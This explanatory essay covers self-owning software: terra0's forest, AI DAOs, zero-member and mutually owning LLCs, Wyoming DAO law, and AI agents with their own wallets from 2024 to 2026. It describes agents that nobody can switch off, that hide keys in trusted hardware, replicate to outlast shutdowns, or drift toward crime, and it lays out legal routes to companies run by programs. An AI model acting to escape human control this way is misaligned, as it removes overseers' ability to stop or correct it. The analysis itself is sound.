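Seidler and colleagues gave the example of a hectare of medium-old spruce, which costs about €10,000 and produces up to 10 cubic metres of wood a year. At €30 a cubic metre, the annual income is €300, which covers the purchase price in about 33 years. They noted that this calculation ignores the value trees gain as they age.

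It also ignores interest. If the forest cost $P$, earns $R$ a year and owes interest at a rate $i$, the repayment takes

$$T = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{R}{R-iP}\right)}{\ln(1+i)}$$

years. At 2 per cent this is about 55 years. At 3 per cent the interest alone is €300 a year, so the forest never gets out of debt. The plan therefore needs lenders who will wait for decades and ask for almost nothing, much like the supporters who were to buy Hearn's first car.

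In theory, the forest passes the key test because only the contract can spend its ether. It passes the profit test only after it has repaid its debts. It passes the title test if the law lets a contract own land.

The contract also relies on whatever the server reports. Someone who controlled the server could report a thousand trees that didn't exist, and the contract would sell far more wood than the forest could replace. In The Elysian's *A self governing forest by Terra0*, Seidler said people always ask what a self-owning forest would do if somebody cut down a tree. Under the 2016 design, the gap might appear on a satellite image up to six months later, and the contract's only response would be to offer less wood.

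By Seidler and colleagues' own count, the simplest version met only three of their seven criteria for an autonomous agent, but they also imagined more capable versions. In the middle one, the contract would do all its own calculations and might sell or grow only the most profitable kinds of tree. That could easily turn the forest into a plantation, which most admirers of a self-owning forest would not want. The most advanced version would be indistinguishable from a fully developed AI and would set up independent copies of itself in other climates.

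### One cubic metre of wood a year

The Institute of Network Cultures' *Terra0* reported in September 2016 that the terra0 group was looking for money and for an institution to back it in case of legal trouble. The group then borrowed a 0.1-hectare plot with about 100 conifers in Brandenburg, 30 kilometres east of Berlin. Weird Economies' *The development of terra0* reports that the group tried counting the trees by hand and with drones, then settled on satellite images because they required the least labour.

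Based on the 2016 figures, a plot of that size would produce one cubic metre of wood a year, worth €30. That was too little to pay for satellite images even once a year, and the group found no buyers for so little timber. A larger forest would have spread the cost of the images over more trees, but terra0 did not own even the small one. Its plan for a forest that would buy itself never got beyond an inventory.

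In 2018 the group planted 100 dahlias for *Flowertokens* and linked each to a token that people could trade. A camera photographed the flowers, and software updated each token as its dahlia grew. Buyers still had to trust terra0 that the camera was pointing at a real dahlia. Weird Economies lists verifying physical things among the problems that the work exposed.

*Premna Daemon*, also from 2018, came much closer to paying its own way. LAS Art Foundation describes it as a bonsai with sensors for soil moisture and temperature, and an Ethereum contract that held visitors' donations. When the bonsai needed water, light or trimming, the contract sent a little ether to the institution exhibiting it, which had agreed to look after the plant only when paid. Four institutions hosted the bonsai in turn, so the arrangement worked in practice.

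A host could have cheated by moving the moisture sensor into dry soil and collecting payments for water that the plant did not need. Museums had little reason to do so, since only a few donated coins were at stake. The donations passed the key test if terra0 could not withdraw them, and nobody was due a profit. But the bonsai itself was still property that people carried from one gallery to another. Its survival was also precarious, because the agreement did not require a host to water it once the donations ran out.

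### From logging to membership

After 2018, terra0 tried to put living things inside legal organizations. It planned a tree in New York for 2021 that would belong to a company whose human owners had given up their shares. In May 2022 it planted a black gum in Pittsburgh for the Carnegie International exhibition and set up a non-profit to lobby for the tree's legal personhood. The Carnegie Museum of Art calls the tree the non-profit's "de facto owner", but the following winter The Allegheny Front's *Carnegie International project seeks legal personhood for a tree* reported that a local college still owned the few square feet of land under the tree. The museum has agreed to support the project for 99 years, and black gums can live for 75 years.

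The group got its forest in 2025, but under a very different plan. LAS Art Foundation's *Autonomous Forest* (2025) consists of two plots near Beelitz, mostly birch and alder. A German non-profit association holds the land, and people around the world can buy digital artworks that each correspond to a small rectangle of it. Buyers who "stake" their artwork, agreeing not to sell it for a time, can vote in a DAO called the Community Council. Peaster (2025) writes in *The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum* that the association must carry out the council's decisions if they are lawful and fit the project's mission, and that the aim is now to take the forest out of the market altogether.

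Selling art raises money much faster than selling wood. Each rectangle covers about 118 square metres, which at the 2016 figures would produce €3.54 worth of wood a year. One artwork costs at least 0.08 ether, which is €200 if ether trades at €2,500. That is more than fifty years of logging income from one rectangle. The buyers do not expect their money back, so the forest has no debt to repay.

Autonomous Forest is a DO by Buterin's definitions because its members make the decisions, and it fails the key test for the same reason. The association holds title for a public purpose and spends the money from sales on buying and managing forest, so it resembles the Danish foundations more than the machine terra0 described in 2016. *Building a DAO Within German Law* (Seidler, 2026) describes several years of work to make the organization compatible with German law and lists foundations among the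 alternatives the group considered.

### An artist made of software

Plantoid had to hire people because it could not make or judge art. In essays from 2016, Trent McConaghy, the founder of Ocean Protocol, proposed an ArtDAO that would make art itself, sell it and learn from the results. It was an example of what he called an AI DAO, an AI that owns itself and that nobody can turn off. Such a program repeatedly takes in information, updates its state and acts, using computers and storage that no single party controls.

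Suppose an ArtDAO makes 50 portraits and 50 landscapes in a week, at a cost of $1 each, and sells two portraits and six landscapes for $30 each. It earns $240 and keeps $140. The next week it makes 25 portraits and 75 landscapes. If they sell at the same rates, it earns $300 and keeps $200. It can keep adjusting this way without understanding why people prefer landscapes, though sales will drop once everyone who wants a landscape has one.

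McConaghy thought an AI could make the decisions that a DAO could not make by itself, and could use the DAO's resources, since it had none of its own. A builder could give an AI a treasury, or replace the voters in an existing DAO with AI. AI programs could also join a DAO as members or contractors until almost no people remained in it. Aragon's *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI* quotes McConaghy's view that the combination could be "way bigger" than either part. He also suggested that DAOs might help AI "wake up", which is a much more speculative claim because giving a program money does not make it sentient.

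The ArtDAO was only an idea. In theory it passes the key and profit tests, though its ownership of the art would depend on the law. But a program that generates pictures is far too large to run on Ethereum, so the ArtDAO would have to rent servers, whose owners could copy or alter the program.

McConaghy was enthusiastic about AI DAOs but warned that software nobody could stop might accumulate great wealth. A program can keep saving long after a rich person would have died and left the money to others. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, $1 million becomes about $131 million in a century. A blockchain's users could still take the money away with a fork like Ethereum's in July 2016, but they would be less likely to agree on one if many of them made a living working for the program.

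Myers had considered a similar danger in her review of Plantoid, imagining an "economic Skynet" that reduces people to gig workers for an algorithm. She thought art DAOs were much more likely to become lifeboats for artists who had lost other support. Her confidence seems reasonable for an artwork that costs $1,000 a flower, but it would be harder to justify for a program that owned power stations.

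McConaghy later proposed Nature 2.0. In the version described in P2P Foundation's *Nature 2.0*, self-owning machines such as cars pay their profits into a fund that provides everyone with a basic income. The machines would then fail the profit test by design, because all of humanity would be the beneficiary. The sums are modest. A car that charged a 10 per cent margin in the earlier taxi example would make $3,400 a year, enough to pay three people $1,000 each. That money would not be available for a basic income if the cars passed the margin on to passengers as lower fares, as Hearn wanted.

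Botto, a current project, is the closest thing to the ArtDAO, but people run it. Fortune (2026) reports that Simon Hudson and his colleagues belong to a DAO that manages Botto, so in Buterin's terms it is a DO. Hudson is still optimistic about DAOs, although many investors and founders have lost enthusiasm for them and a few large token holders often decide the votes.

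## Whether the law lets an ownerless program hold property

A program with sole control of a private key can spend bitcoin without anyone's permission, but it cannot use the key to own a forest, register a car or open a bank account. It must do those things through an entity the law treats as a person. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) gives the example of a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. The program can collect the ransom in bitcoin, but it cannot lease a building or sue a supplier who cheats.

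Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, points out that a program is itself property. Its author may therefore be unable to make it ownerless just by giving it up. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that property law reassigns abandoned things so that they do not stay ownerless. One way is accession, or ownership by connection, which generally favours the owner of whatever the abandoned thing is attached to. If Maxwell had renounced StorJ, the owner of the server it ran on might have had as good a claim to it as anyone. Fagan adds that programs able to copy and govern themselves complicate these rules.

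Maxwell had planned to give each copy of StorJ a corporation, which its users would technically have owned. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, went further and described a company that nobody owns.

### A company whose last member leaves

In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back its own shares until it has no shareholders, much as terra0's forest was later meant to buy back its tokens. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, applied the idea to the limited liability company, or LLC, a legal person that people form under US state law. Its owners, called members, are normally not liable for its debts. Statutes fix much of a corporation's structure, but the members of an LLC can arrange it largely as they like in a private contract, the operating agreement.

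Suppose a programmer, Nora, has written software that runs a network of vending machines. It pays people in bitcoin to fill the machines and checks that they have done so. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps that would give this software a company:

1. Nora files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever the software decides.
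3. She transfers the machines and her rights in the software to the company.
4. She withdraws, leaving the company without members.

The company still owns the machines, and it can sign contracts, sue and be sued. The software makes the company's decisions but does not become a legal person itself. Bayern thinks the practical effect is nearly the same as if it did.

The second step relies on an ordinary kind of contract term. A mortgage contract can tie the interest rate to a published index, so that a change in the index changes what the borrower owes. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) applies the same reasoning to everything a company does. If outsiders can observe what a program has decided, an agreement can give that decision legal effect.

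The program doesn't have to be intelligent, but it needs a way to respond to lawsuits, because a company that ignores one can lose by default. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer with authority only to defend the company.

### Ninety days without a member

Several states have based their LLC law on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under the model, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern noticed that this rule is not on the statute's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. Nora could therefore write an agreement that lets the company go without members forever. An official comment added in 2013 supports his reading, because it describes the dissolution rules as defaults, apart from those that let courts and state officials close a company.

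New York's statute is a weaker basis because a judge could easily decide that the period it allows has to end. A company can go 180 days without members, or any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", as Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017) note in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. LoPucki finds Bayern's reading questionable under both statutes.

Bayern's proposal needs only one state to accept it, because under the American internal affairs doctrine, the state where a company was formed governs its internal arrangements, even if all its business is elsewhere. Nora could put her vending machines in New York and form the company in Virginia, where an LLC can begin without a member and the statute sets no default time limit for finding one.

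German law is less accommodating. A company there can lose its last member by accident, for instance if the sole owner dies and leaves her shares to the company. Some German scholars think such a company can continue indefinitely and others think it illegal, but the prevailing view is that it can exist only until somebody winds it up. One reason is that a company without members has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and his co-authors reply that this argument is much weaker when a program can make them. A second reason is that founders could use such companies to get around the law of foundations, which remains a concern even if a program can make the decisions.

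### Companies that own each other

If a state requires at least one member, that member can be another company. Nora forms two LLCs and binds both to follow the program. She makes each LLC a member of the other, then leaves both. Each still has a member, so the ninety-day rule never applies. LoPucki accepts that this version works and thinks it is probably possible in all or nearly all US states.

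Corporations face an extra obstacle because statutes usually bar shares held in such a circle from voting, so that directors can't use them to stay in office. The typical LLC statute has no such rule, and Bayern adds that the two companies would not need to vote anyway, because their agreements already require them to follow the program.

Bayern had also assumed that every corporation needs a board of human directors. LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation in Delaware, with a charter that replaced the board with an LLC. The state accepted the charter, then accepted an annual report that named no director, and in August 2017 it still listed the corporation as in good standing. This shows that the registry will process the forms, but it is much weaker evidence of what a judge would do if somebody challenged the corporation. LoPucki also did not test whether the corporation could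 run without people.

A program could also have a company whose members are powerless. In Bayern's example, the founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members. Any business decision or change to the agreement needs the consent of 990 of them, and 20 have promised to vote no. Eleven refusals are enough to block a proposal, so the arrangement works as long as at least 11 of the 20 keep their promise. It becomes less safe as the company accumulates money. If the company saved $5 million, the members could get $5,000 each by agreeing to share it out, and the 20 would want their share as much as anyone.

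Leaving Nora as the sole member with ordinary powers would be simpler still, but she could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money.

### What a court might do

Bayern's most persistent critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018), he argues partly from New York's definition of an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", which he takes to mean that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern replies that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute provides for periods without members. He also points out that several states let people register "shelf" companies, which have no members until somebody wants to use them.

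Bayern has the stronger argument, but his examples don't fully support it. A shelf company lacks a member only until its first one joins, and a family company whose owner has died lacks one only until an heir takes over. Legislators who allowed for such temporary gaps had not necessarily considered a company that would never have a member again.

Scherer also expects courts to reject the result as absurd, even if the wording permits it. In response, Bayern imagines a robot whose company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and go to court. Bayern asks what a judge could sensibly do. Returning the house to the seller, who has already been paid, would be unfair to the company, and the neighbours have suffered no obvious wrong that would entitle them to sue.

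A judge could let the sale stand and still order the company to sell the house and close. Under the model statute's default rule, members and former members share whatever a company distributes, so the proceeds would go to Nora, the founder, even though she had left. She, her heirs or her creditors would therefore have a much stronger reason to sue than the neighbours would. Nora can prevent this by using the operating agreement to give up her share. LoPucki suggests a further precaution for corporations, in which the founder acts through another company that renounces any claim and then dissolves, so that nobody is left to claim the money.

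Bayern notes that even if the company did have to dissolve, winding up can take years, during which the company can still own property and go to court.

The plan could also fail if the company has not signed its own operating agreement. Smith, Miller and Pfingsten, in *Drawing the Line*, describe *Wythe Berry v. Goldman*, a New York appeal decision under which an operating agreement does not bind an LLC that has not signed it. Nora should therefore sign once for herself and once for the company before she leaves, since afterwards there may be nobody with authority to sign for it.

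No court appears to have ruled on a company that a founder deliberately left to a program. Bayern's reading of the model statute is plausible, but the pair of companies that own each other looks safer because it doesn't require a company to remain permanently without members.

### Why LoPucki feared them

Bayern saw few drawbacks in letting people experiment, because a program with one willing human helper can already do almost everything that a program with its own company could.

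LoPucki disagreed because a helper can lose his nerve or go to prison. He expected algorithmic entities, his term for companies that programs control without human participation, to do best in crime, where having nobody to punish is the greatest advantage. A human who arranges a bombing could be killed or imprisoned, but a program could lose only the money it spends. The police could still arrest the people the program hired, which LoPucki somewhat neglects, but they could not threaten the program itself.

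The two also disagree about whether the founder could be held responsible for harm the program causes. Bayern argues that an LLC would not protect Nora if she negligently released something dangerous, because it shields members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own wrongs. LoPucki replies that if she gave the program a general goal, such as making money, and it later arranged a crime, prosecutors might not be able to prove she intended it.

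Copying makes such companies harder to remove. LoPucki imagines a program with a company in each of ten jurisdictions, all considering a ban that has a 90 per cent chance of passing. On average, one company survives. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

With 44 jurisdictions, the probability exceeds 99 per cent. The true probability would be lower because governments often copy one another's laws, but a program can set up companies far faster than legislators can pass bans. In some places, forming a company cost $70 and took an hour.

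Stan Larimer had claimed that a DAC's software made it impossible to regulate, and LoPucki reached a similar conclusion from company law. Businesses can register wherever the rules suit them, and governments earn fees from registrations. In the mid-2000s Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue this way. LoPucki argued that governments therefore compete to offer the fewest restrictions, and that if one state banned algorithmic control, founders would register in another.

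Officials would also struggle to find the companies to ban. LoPucki cites a team led by J.C. Sharman that asked 3,773 firms in 181 countries to set up anonymous companies. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent required no identity documents at all. LoPucki wanted every company to disclose the people behind it, but thought Congress was unlikely to pass a bill that would have begun to require this. Congress did pass the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

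His theory of competition is less convincing for companies without members. A state that abolished secrecy would lose a lot of business because many customers want it, but so few want a memberless company that a state could ban such companies and lose almost none. The ban would mostly stop honest founders, though, since, as Bayern observes, a dishonest one could put a false name on the membership list.

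### Wyoming's algorithmic companies

In 2021, Wyoming seemed to let programs run companies. The Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021) summarises a law that treats a DAO as a special kind of LLC, which smart contracts may manage "in whole or in part". Founders had to choose between a member-managed DAO and an algorithmically managed one. According to Frost Brown Todd's *Wyoming Paves Way for DAO Legal Company Status*, the law did not define algorithmic management, but it required the smart contracts to be working before anyone could register that kind of DAO.

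The category ended after a year, when legislators dropped the choice between the two kinds of DAO in 2022. According to the National Law Review, they had recognised that DAOs need people as well as automation. Under *Wyo. Stat. Ann. § 17-31-109*, as it stands in 2026, management belongs to the members, or to "the members and any applicable smart contracts", so a smart contract can no longer be the sole manager. It must also be possible to update or modify every smart contract the DAO uses, which rules out the permanent code that would suit a self-owning program.

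The members can close the DAO by majority vote. Under the 2022 amending act, each member's vote is proportional to the digital assets they contributed, unless the DAO's documents provide otherwise, so someone who put in six of the first ten ether would have 60 per cent of the vote. A DAO also dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, under *Wyo. Stat. § 17-31-114*. According to CryptoSlate, it can also be dissolved if a natural person no longer controls it. A company that Nora had left to her vending software would therefore not survive as a Wyoming DAO.

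An ownerless company might survive as an ordinary Wyoming LLC. Legislators closed the DAO route to such companies, but the 2021 act leaves the law unchanged for companies that do not elect to become DAOs, and Wyoming's ordinary LLC statute derives from the model that Bayern relies on. Closing the DAO route counts against LoPucki's prediction that states would compete to impose no restrictions, though not against his point that a founder can look for a more permissive law.

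Tennessee avoided the word "autonomous" altogether and calls its version a decentralized organization, Buterin's term for one that people run.

### Laws against AI personhood

Other legislatures have addressed whether the program itself can be a legal person. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants and the weather, among other things.

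These laws would stop a judge from declaring Nora's software a person. They probably would not affect her company, because the company is already a legal person and nobody is claiming that the software is one. The LLC owns the machines, and its agreement only refers to a computer.

Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, comes closer to covering Bayern's method. It would bar an AI system from holding title to property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Nora could still argue that her software holds no office and that the company merely follows a contract, but a court might reject that argument. She could avoid the question by forming the company in another state.

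### What a founder can set up today

The three tests of self-ownership give different results for these arrangements. The most important test here is who has legal authority over the company's money, since no statute can stop a host from copying a private key.

| Arrangement | Title test | Profit test | Key test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC without members | Passes, if a court accepts that the time limit is waivable | Passes, if the founder gives up her share | Passes |
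| Two LLCs that own each other | Passes for the pair, though each has an owner | Passes on the same condition | Passes |
| LLC with powerless members | Fails | Depends on the agreement | Passes while enough members refuse to act |
| Wyoming DAO | Fails | Depends on the agreement | Fails |

The most promising approach is therefore to set up the pair of LLCs in the United States. Under the prevailing German view, a company without members could exist only until somebody wound it up.

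Each arrangement still needs people, though none of them has to own the company or decide what it does. Somebody has to form the companies and sign the agreements. Under the model statute, an LLC must keep an office in its home state and an agent there to receive legal papers, though the agent can be a hired firm. The LLC also needs a lawyer if it goes to court. A bank will probably want somebody's identity papers too. Sharman obtained an account at one of the five largest US banks for a Nevada corporation whose incorporation documents did not name him, but he still had to send a scan of his driving licence.

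In return, the program's company could sue a host who stole the program's coins, a remedy StorJ never had. Other people could also sue the company, and Bayern suggests that a court might enforce its judgment by accessing the computer that runs the program and seizing the private keys.

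## AI agents with money of their own, 2024 to 2026

StorJ needed people to write a script for every new host. Large language models can now do much of that work. They are trained on vast amounts of text to continue any text they are given. With a browser and a command line, they can also fill in forms, write code and order services. Programmers call a model with such tools an AI agent. In 2024 people began giving these agents money, as McConaghy had imagined in his essays on AI DAOs.

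### A chatbot's fortune

In June 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, released a chatbot called Truth Terminal on X. He built it on the freely available Llama model and trained it further through conversations with a version of Anthropic's Claude, according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that the bot wanted to set up its own money-making operation and win "a chance to escape into the wild". The investor Marc Andreessen began chatting with it and gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. By Ayrey's account, Andreessen first checked privately that the bot was truly autonomous.

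That October an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to a new joke currency, Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. The bot started promoting the coin at once, without prompting from Ayrey, according to The Information. GOAT's total value peaked at about $1 billion, and joke coins like it made Truth Terminal a millionaire.

*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes Truth Terminal as managing its own wallet. But Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that the founder, Ayrey, sold the bot's holdings of another joke coin to a private buyer. If Ayrey can sell the coins, the bot fails the key test of self-ownership. Ayrey also considered putting the assets in a charitable trust, with a board to guide the bot. That arrangement would resemble a Danish foundation more than StorJ.

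The bot did not earn its money by selling a service, as StorJ was supposed to do. Andreessen's gift was like the donations to Plantoid, and the rest of its money depended on speculators who enjoyed the joke. A manager interviewed by Hu and colleagues said that such buyers treat their stake as a game token and don't much care if they lose it.

### Agents locked in a chip

Nous Research, which develops AI models, objected that agents like Truth Terminal cannot prove their autonomy, since a person with the password could be writing the posts. Its own agent, TEE_HEE, keeps the password to its X account and the private key to its Ethereum wallet inside trusted hardware. If the hardware works as intended, no human can log in as the agent or spend its money. X can still suspend the account, and whoever has the machine can switch it off. The Bitcoin Wiki had proposed nearly the same arrangement for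 StorJ's wallet more than a decade earlier.

Spore.fun went further and let such agents reproduce. Each agent starts by issuing its own coin on Pump.fun, a website for creating joke currencies, and its prospects depend on the coin's success. A developer of Spore.fun told Hu and colleagues that his team had added a kill switch, which makes the server stop running an agent if the market value of its coin falls for two weeks. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a proposal for agents that outlive the people they serve, cites the experiment as evidence for agents that pay their own way "with no human able to reach in and stop them", but the developer's account contradicts this.

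The switch may work automatically, but people chose its rule, which favours agents that are good at promoting a coin. StorJ's copies were supposed to compete for customers with files to store, whereas an agent on Spore.fun could do useful work and still be shut down because traders had moved on to another coin.

Hu and colleagues studied why people build agents this way. They interviewed 13 people who had deployed them, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recorded talks, eight of them from an Ethereum conference in 2025. The most common reason was distrust of people. One developer said that investors feel safer when an agent holds the keys, because a human founder might suddenly sell all the coins. The same developer admitted that the team still controlled whether its agent ran, and so remained legally responsible for it. Another said that most of today's agents would collapse if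 somebody cut off their data feeds or access to a model.

Most of the interviewees build or finance such systems, and the researchers recruited some of them through referrals. The study is therefore good evidence of what builders hope for, but not of how well the agents perform. Their admissions are more persuasive than their praise, because they had an incentive to present their agents as independent.

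### Automaton

In February 2026 Sigil Wen announced an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". He called the software Automaton and gave it away for anyone to run. Its published guide, Conway Research's *Automaton*, describes something very close to StorJ with a language model in charge:

1. A person installs the program and writes its first instruction, which might be to find some way of making money.
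2. The program generates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign up for computing services.
3. It then works in a loop, in which the model reads the agent's balance and history, chooses an action, carries it out and looks at the result.
4. If the balance runs low, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. At zero it stops.
5. If it prospers, it rents another machine, puts money in a new wallet and writes the first instruction for a child.

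Switching to a cheaper model saves money but may make the agent worse at earning it. Suppose an agent has $20 and its best model costs $4 a day, so it can run for five days. If it switches to a model that costs $1 a day when $8 remains, it can run for eleven days, but it uses the weaker model for the last eight.

Automaton doesn't solve the host problem. The guide doesn't describe any chip to hide the wallet's key from the person who runs the machine, so an agent on an ordinary computer fails the key test. An agent's creator also has the right to inspect every change the agent makes to itself. Many agents rent their machines from Wen's service, Conway Cloud, which could shut all of those agents down. They pay in dollar-pegged tokens, which the issuer may be able to freeze.

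Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reports that more than 18,000 agents registered within days. Wen was paying many of their bills. In TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview, he says he loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents used them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his credit cards. He would not say which of the agents' strategies made money, because traders do not advertise an advantage they have found. That is a fair reason to keep an individual agent's strategy secret, but it leaves no evidence that the agents as a whole could cover their running costs.

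Somebody also launched a coin called CONWAY, which speculators traded. Its total value briefly passed $11 million before the price fell sharply. According to Nancy, the coin's promoters claimed that part of the trading fees would go to Wen.

### Fifty earned, 2,370 spent

The few published accounts of individual agents mostly describe losses. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, vmxd examined a program whose pitch closely matches Automaton's. In 14 days, the program completed 276 goals, spent $39 and earned nothing. vmxd thought the engineering was good but the premise was broken.

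An agent called Sami publishes its own accounts. The title of one post, *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned* (samiopenlife), gives no currency, but the earnings covered about 2 per cent of the costs. Sami had written 45 articles and built a website, with two members, where agents could comment on one another's work.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* makes Sami sound more successful. It reports that a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and walked away, that five ran out of money, and that Sami survived by doing what any freelancer would do. If Sami's figures are in dollars, the two accounts conflict. Sami spent 2,370 in 79 days, or 30 a day, so $600 would have lasted less than three weeks and somebody must have paid for the rest.

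On a platform called build or die, users give an agent a deposit and watch what it does. *The Graveyard*, published by the platform, lists 66 agents that have stopped. One ran for 653 cycles and had just added a pop-up to collect email addresses when it stopped. Another repeatedly wrote the date in a file, read it back and slept for five minutes. Users ended some of the agents, which could not happen to a program that owned itself.

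These sources are a poor sample, because a page of defunct agents leaves out those still running, and someone with a profitable agent might well keep quiet about it. But a survey of the field, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), also places agents that fund themselves through income on a blockchain among the rarest kinds.

### When an agent breaks even

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that can obtain the resources to keep itself running and can plan and act without continuing human help. It describes four levels leading to this. At the first level, a sponsor pays the agent's bills and can end it by closing an account. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host. At the third, it can copy itself to other hosts, and at the fourth, it can also change its methods and code when conditions change.

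Automaton's design puts it at the top of this scale. An agent like Sami is still at the bottom, judging by its accounts. Maxwell's StorJ would have reached the third level with its plain copies and come close to the fourth with its mutated copies.

To fund itself, an agent must expect to earn at least what it spends on its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The cost of failure is easy to underestimate. Suppose a job pays $20, but only if the work is acceptable, and each attempt costs $6. If an attempt costs $c$, the job pays $p$ and the agent succeeds with probability $q$, it makes money only when

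$$q > \frac{c}{p}.$$

An agent that spends $6 on each attempt at a $20 job has to succeed more than 30 per cent of the time to make a profit. At 40 per cent it makes $2 an attempt on average, and at 25 per cent it loses $1. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of realistic freelance projects. At that rate, an attempt at a $20 job would have to cost less than 50 cents. Agents have improved a great deal since that test, and some models cost only about a dollar an hour to run, so it is getting easier for an agent to earn more than it spends.

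Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. At a dollar an hour, running the agent all week would cost $168 and leave $32. But the income depended on a publishing platform that could change its terms at any time, and few people probably wanted to read so many posts.

An agent that copies itself also has to make copies faster than hosts shut them down. Suppose 100 copies each save enough to pay for a new copy every ten weeks, while hosts close each account after eight weeks on average. The group gains 10 copies in the first week and loses about 12, so it will die out even though every copy makes a profit. Hosts could therefore stop such a group by closing accounts a little faster, without finding every copy. In reply to this sort of argument, Qu and colleagues say that cloud companies and governments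 can make such agents rare but cannot rule them out.

Qu and colleagues also ask who would profit from the copies. The developer could share one wallet with all of them, or let each keep its own wallet and tax it. If the tax were 20 per cent of anything above $100, a copy with $150 would send the developer $10. Only copies that kept everything would pass the profit test. The researchers expect shared wallets and taxes to appear first, because developers want to be paid. StorJ's children, by contrast, would have stopped paying once they had repaid their investors and their parent.

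Qu and colleagues separate an agent's independence from its goals, and assume that it keeps the goals its developer gave it. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* similarly distinguishes self-sovereign agents from rogue ones, because an agent might pay its bills through honest work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent may gradually turn to crime without being told to, if it keeps whatever methods earn the most and spam or fraud earns more than honest work.

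### Paying and judging strangers

A standard called x402 now lets services accept a signed payment instead of a password, much as Buterin had wanted in 2013. It uses a status code that the designers of the web reserved decades ago for "payment required". An agent requests some data, the server replies with the code and a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The agent doesn't need an account, and if the server takes the payment but doesn't deliver what was requested, the agent loses only the price of one request.

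It is harder for an agent to know whom to pay than to make the payment. Another standard, ERC-8004, launched on Ethereum in January 2026 to help agents judge strangers. It consists of public registers in which agents list their services and customers leave reviews. A further register, for independent checks of an agent's work, had not opened by mid-May. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry up to 13 May on the three blockchains with the most activity. They opened the files that the entries pointed to and looked for groups of reviewers who acted together.

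| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of forging a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as part of a Sybil attack | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid review after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

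Only about 12,000 of some 173,000 registered agents therefore offered a service, which is a good reason to be wary of Automaton's 18,000 registrations. The reviews are even less reliable. The standard forbids owners to review their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet for less than a cent. Douceur showed in 2002 why a network without a central authority can't prevent one person from using several identities.

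Reviewers may attach proof that they paid the agent. Requiring this proof would make false reviews more expensive, but not by much if the agent's owner is secretly the customer, since the payment comes straight back to him.

ERC-8004 treats each agent's identity as a token that its holder can sell, so a fraudster can buy an agent with good reviews. The arrangement also presumes that agents have owners. On Ethereum, 1 per cent of wallets held 58.5 per cent of the registered agents.

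Agents can also hire people. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a website where agents pay humans to do tasks in the physical world. Maxwell and Buterin had both planned for this, but Qu and colleagues worry more that an agent could become a capital owner that uses human labour for its own growth, or could recruit people for crimes. An agent that pays someone to deliver a parcel also still has difficulty finding out whether it arrived.

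### Rules that nobody can read in advance

Writers in 2013 trusted companies without managers partly because the companies' rules would be fixed and public. This makes sense for a short program. Suppose a contract pays $1 to any host that proves it still has Ruth's file, and nothing to anyone else. A programmer can read both cases and know how the contract will treat every possible message.

Now suppose that a language model makes the payments, with a written instruction to pay honest hosts. The programmer can read the instruction. If the model is open, she can also download the billions of numbers that make it up. Neither will tell her what happens when a host sends a touching story about a broken disk, so she has to test it. If she sends 1,000 such stories and the model makes no mistakes, she can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent, because

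$$(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05.$$

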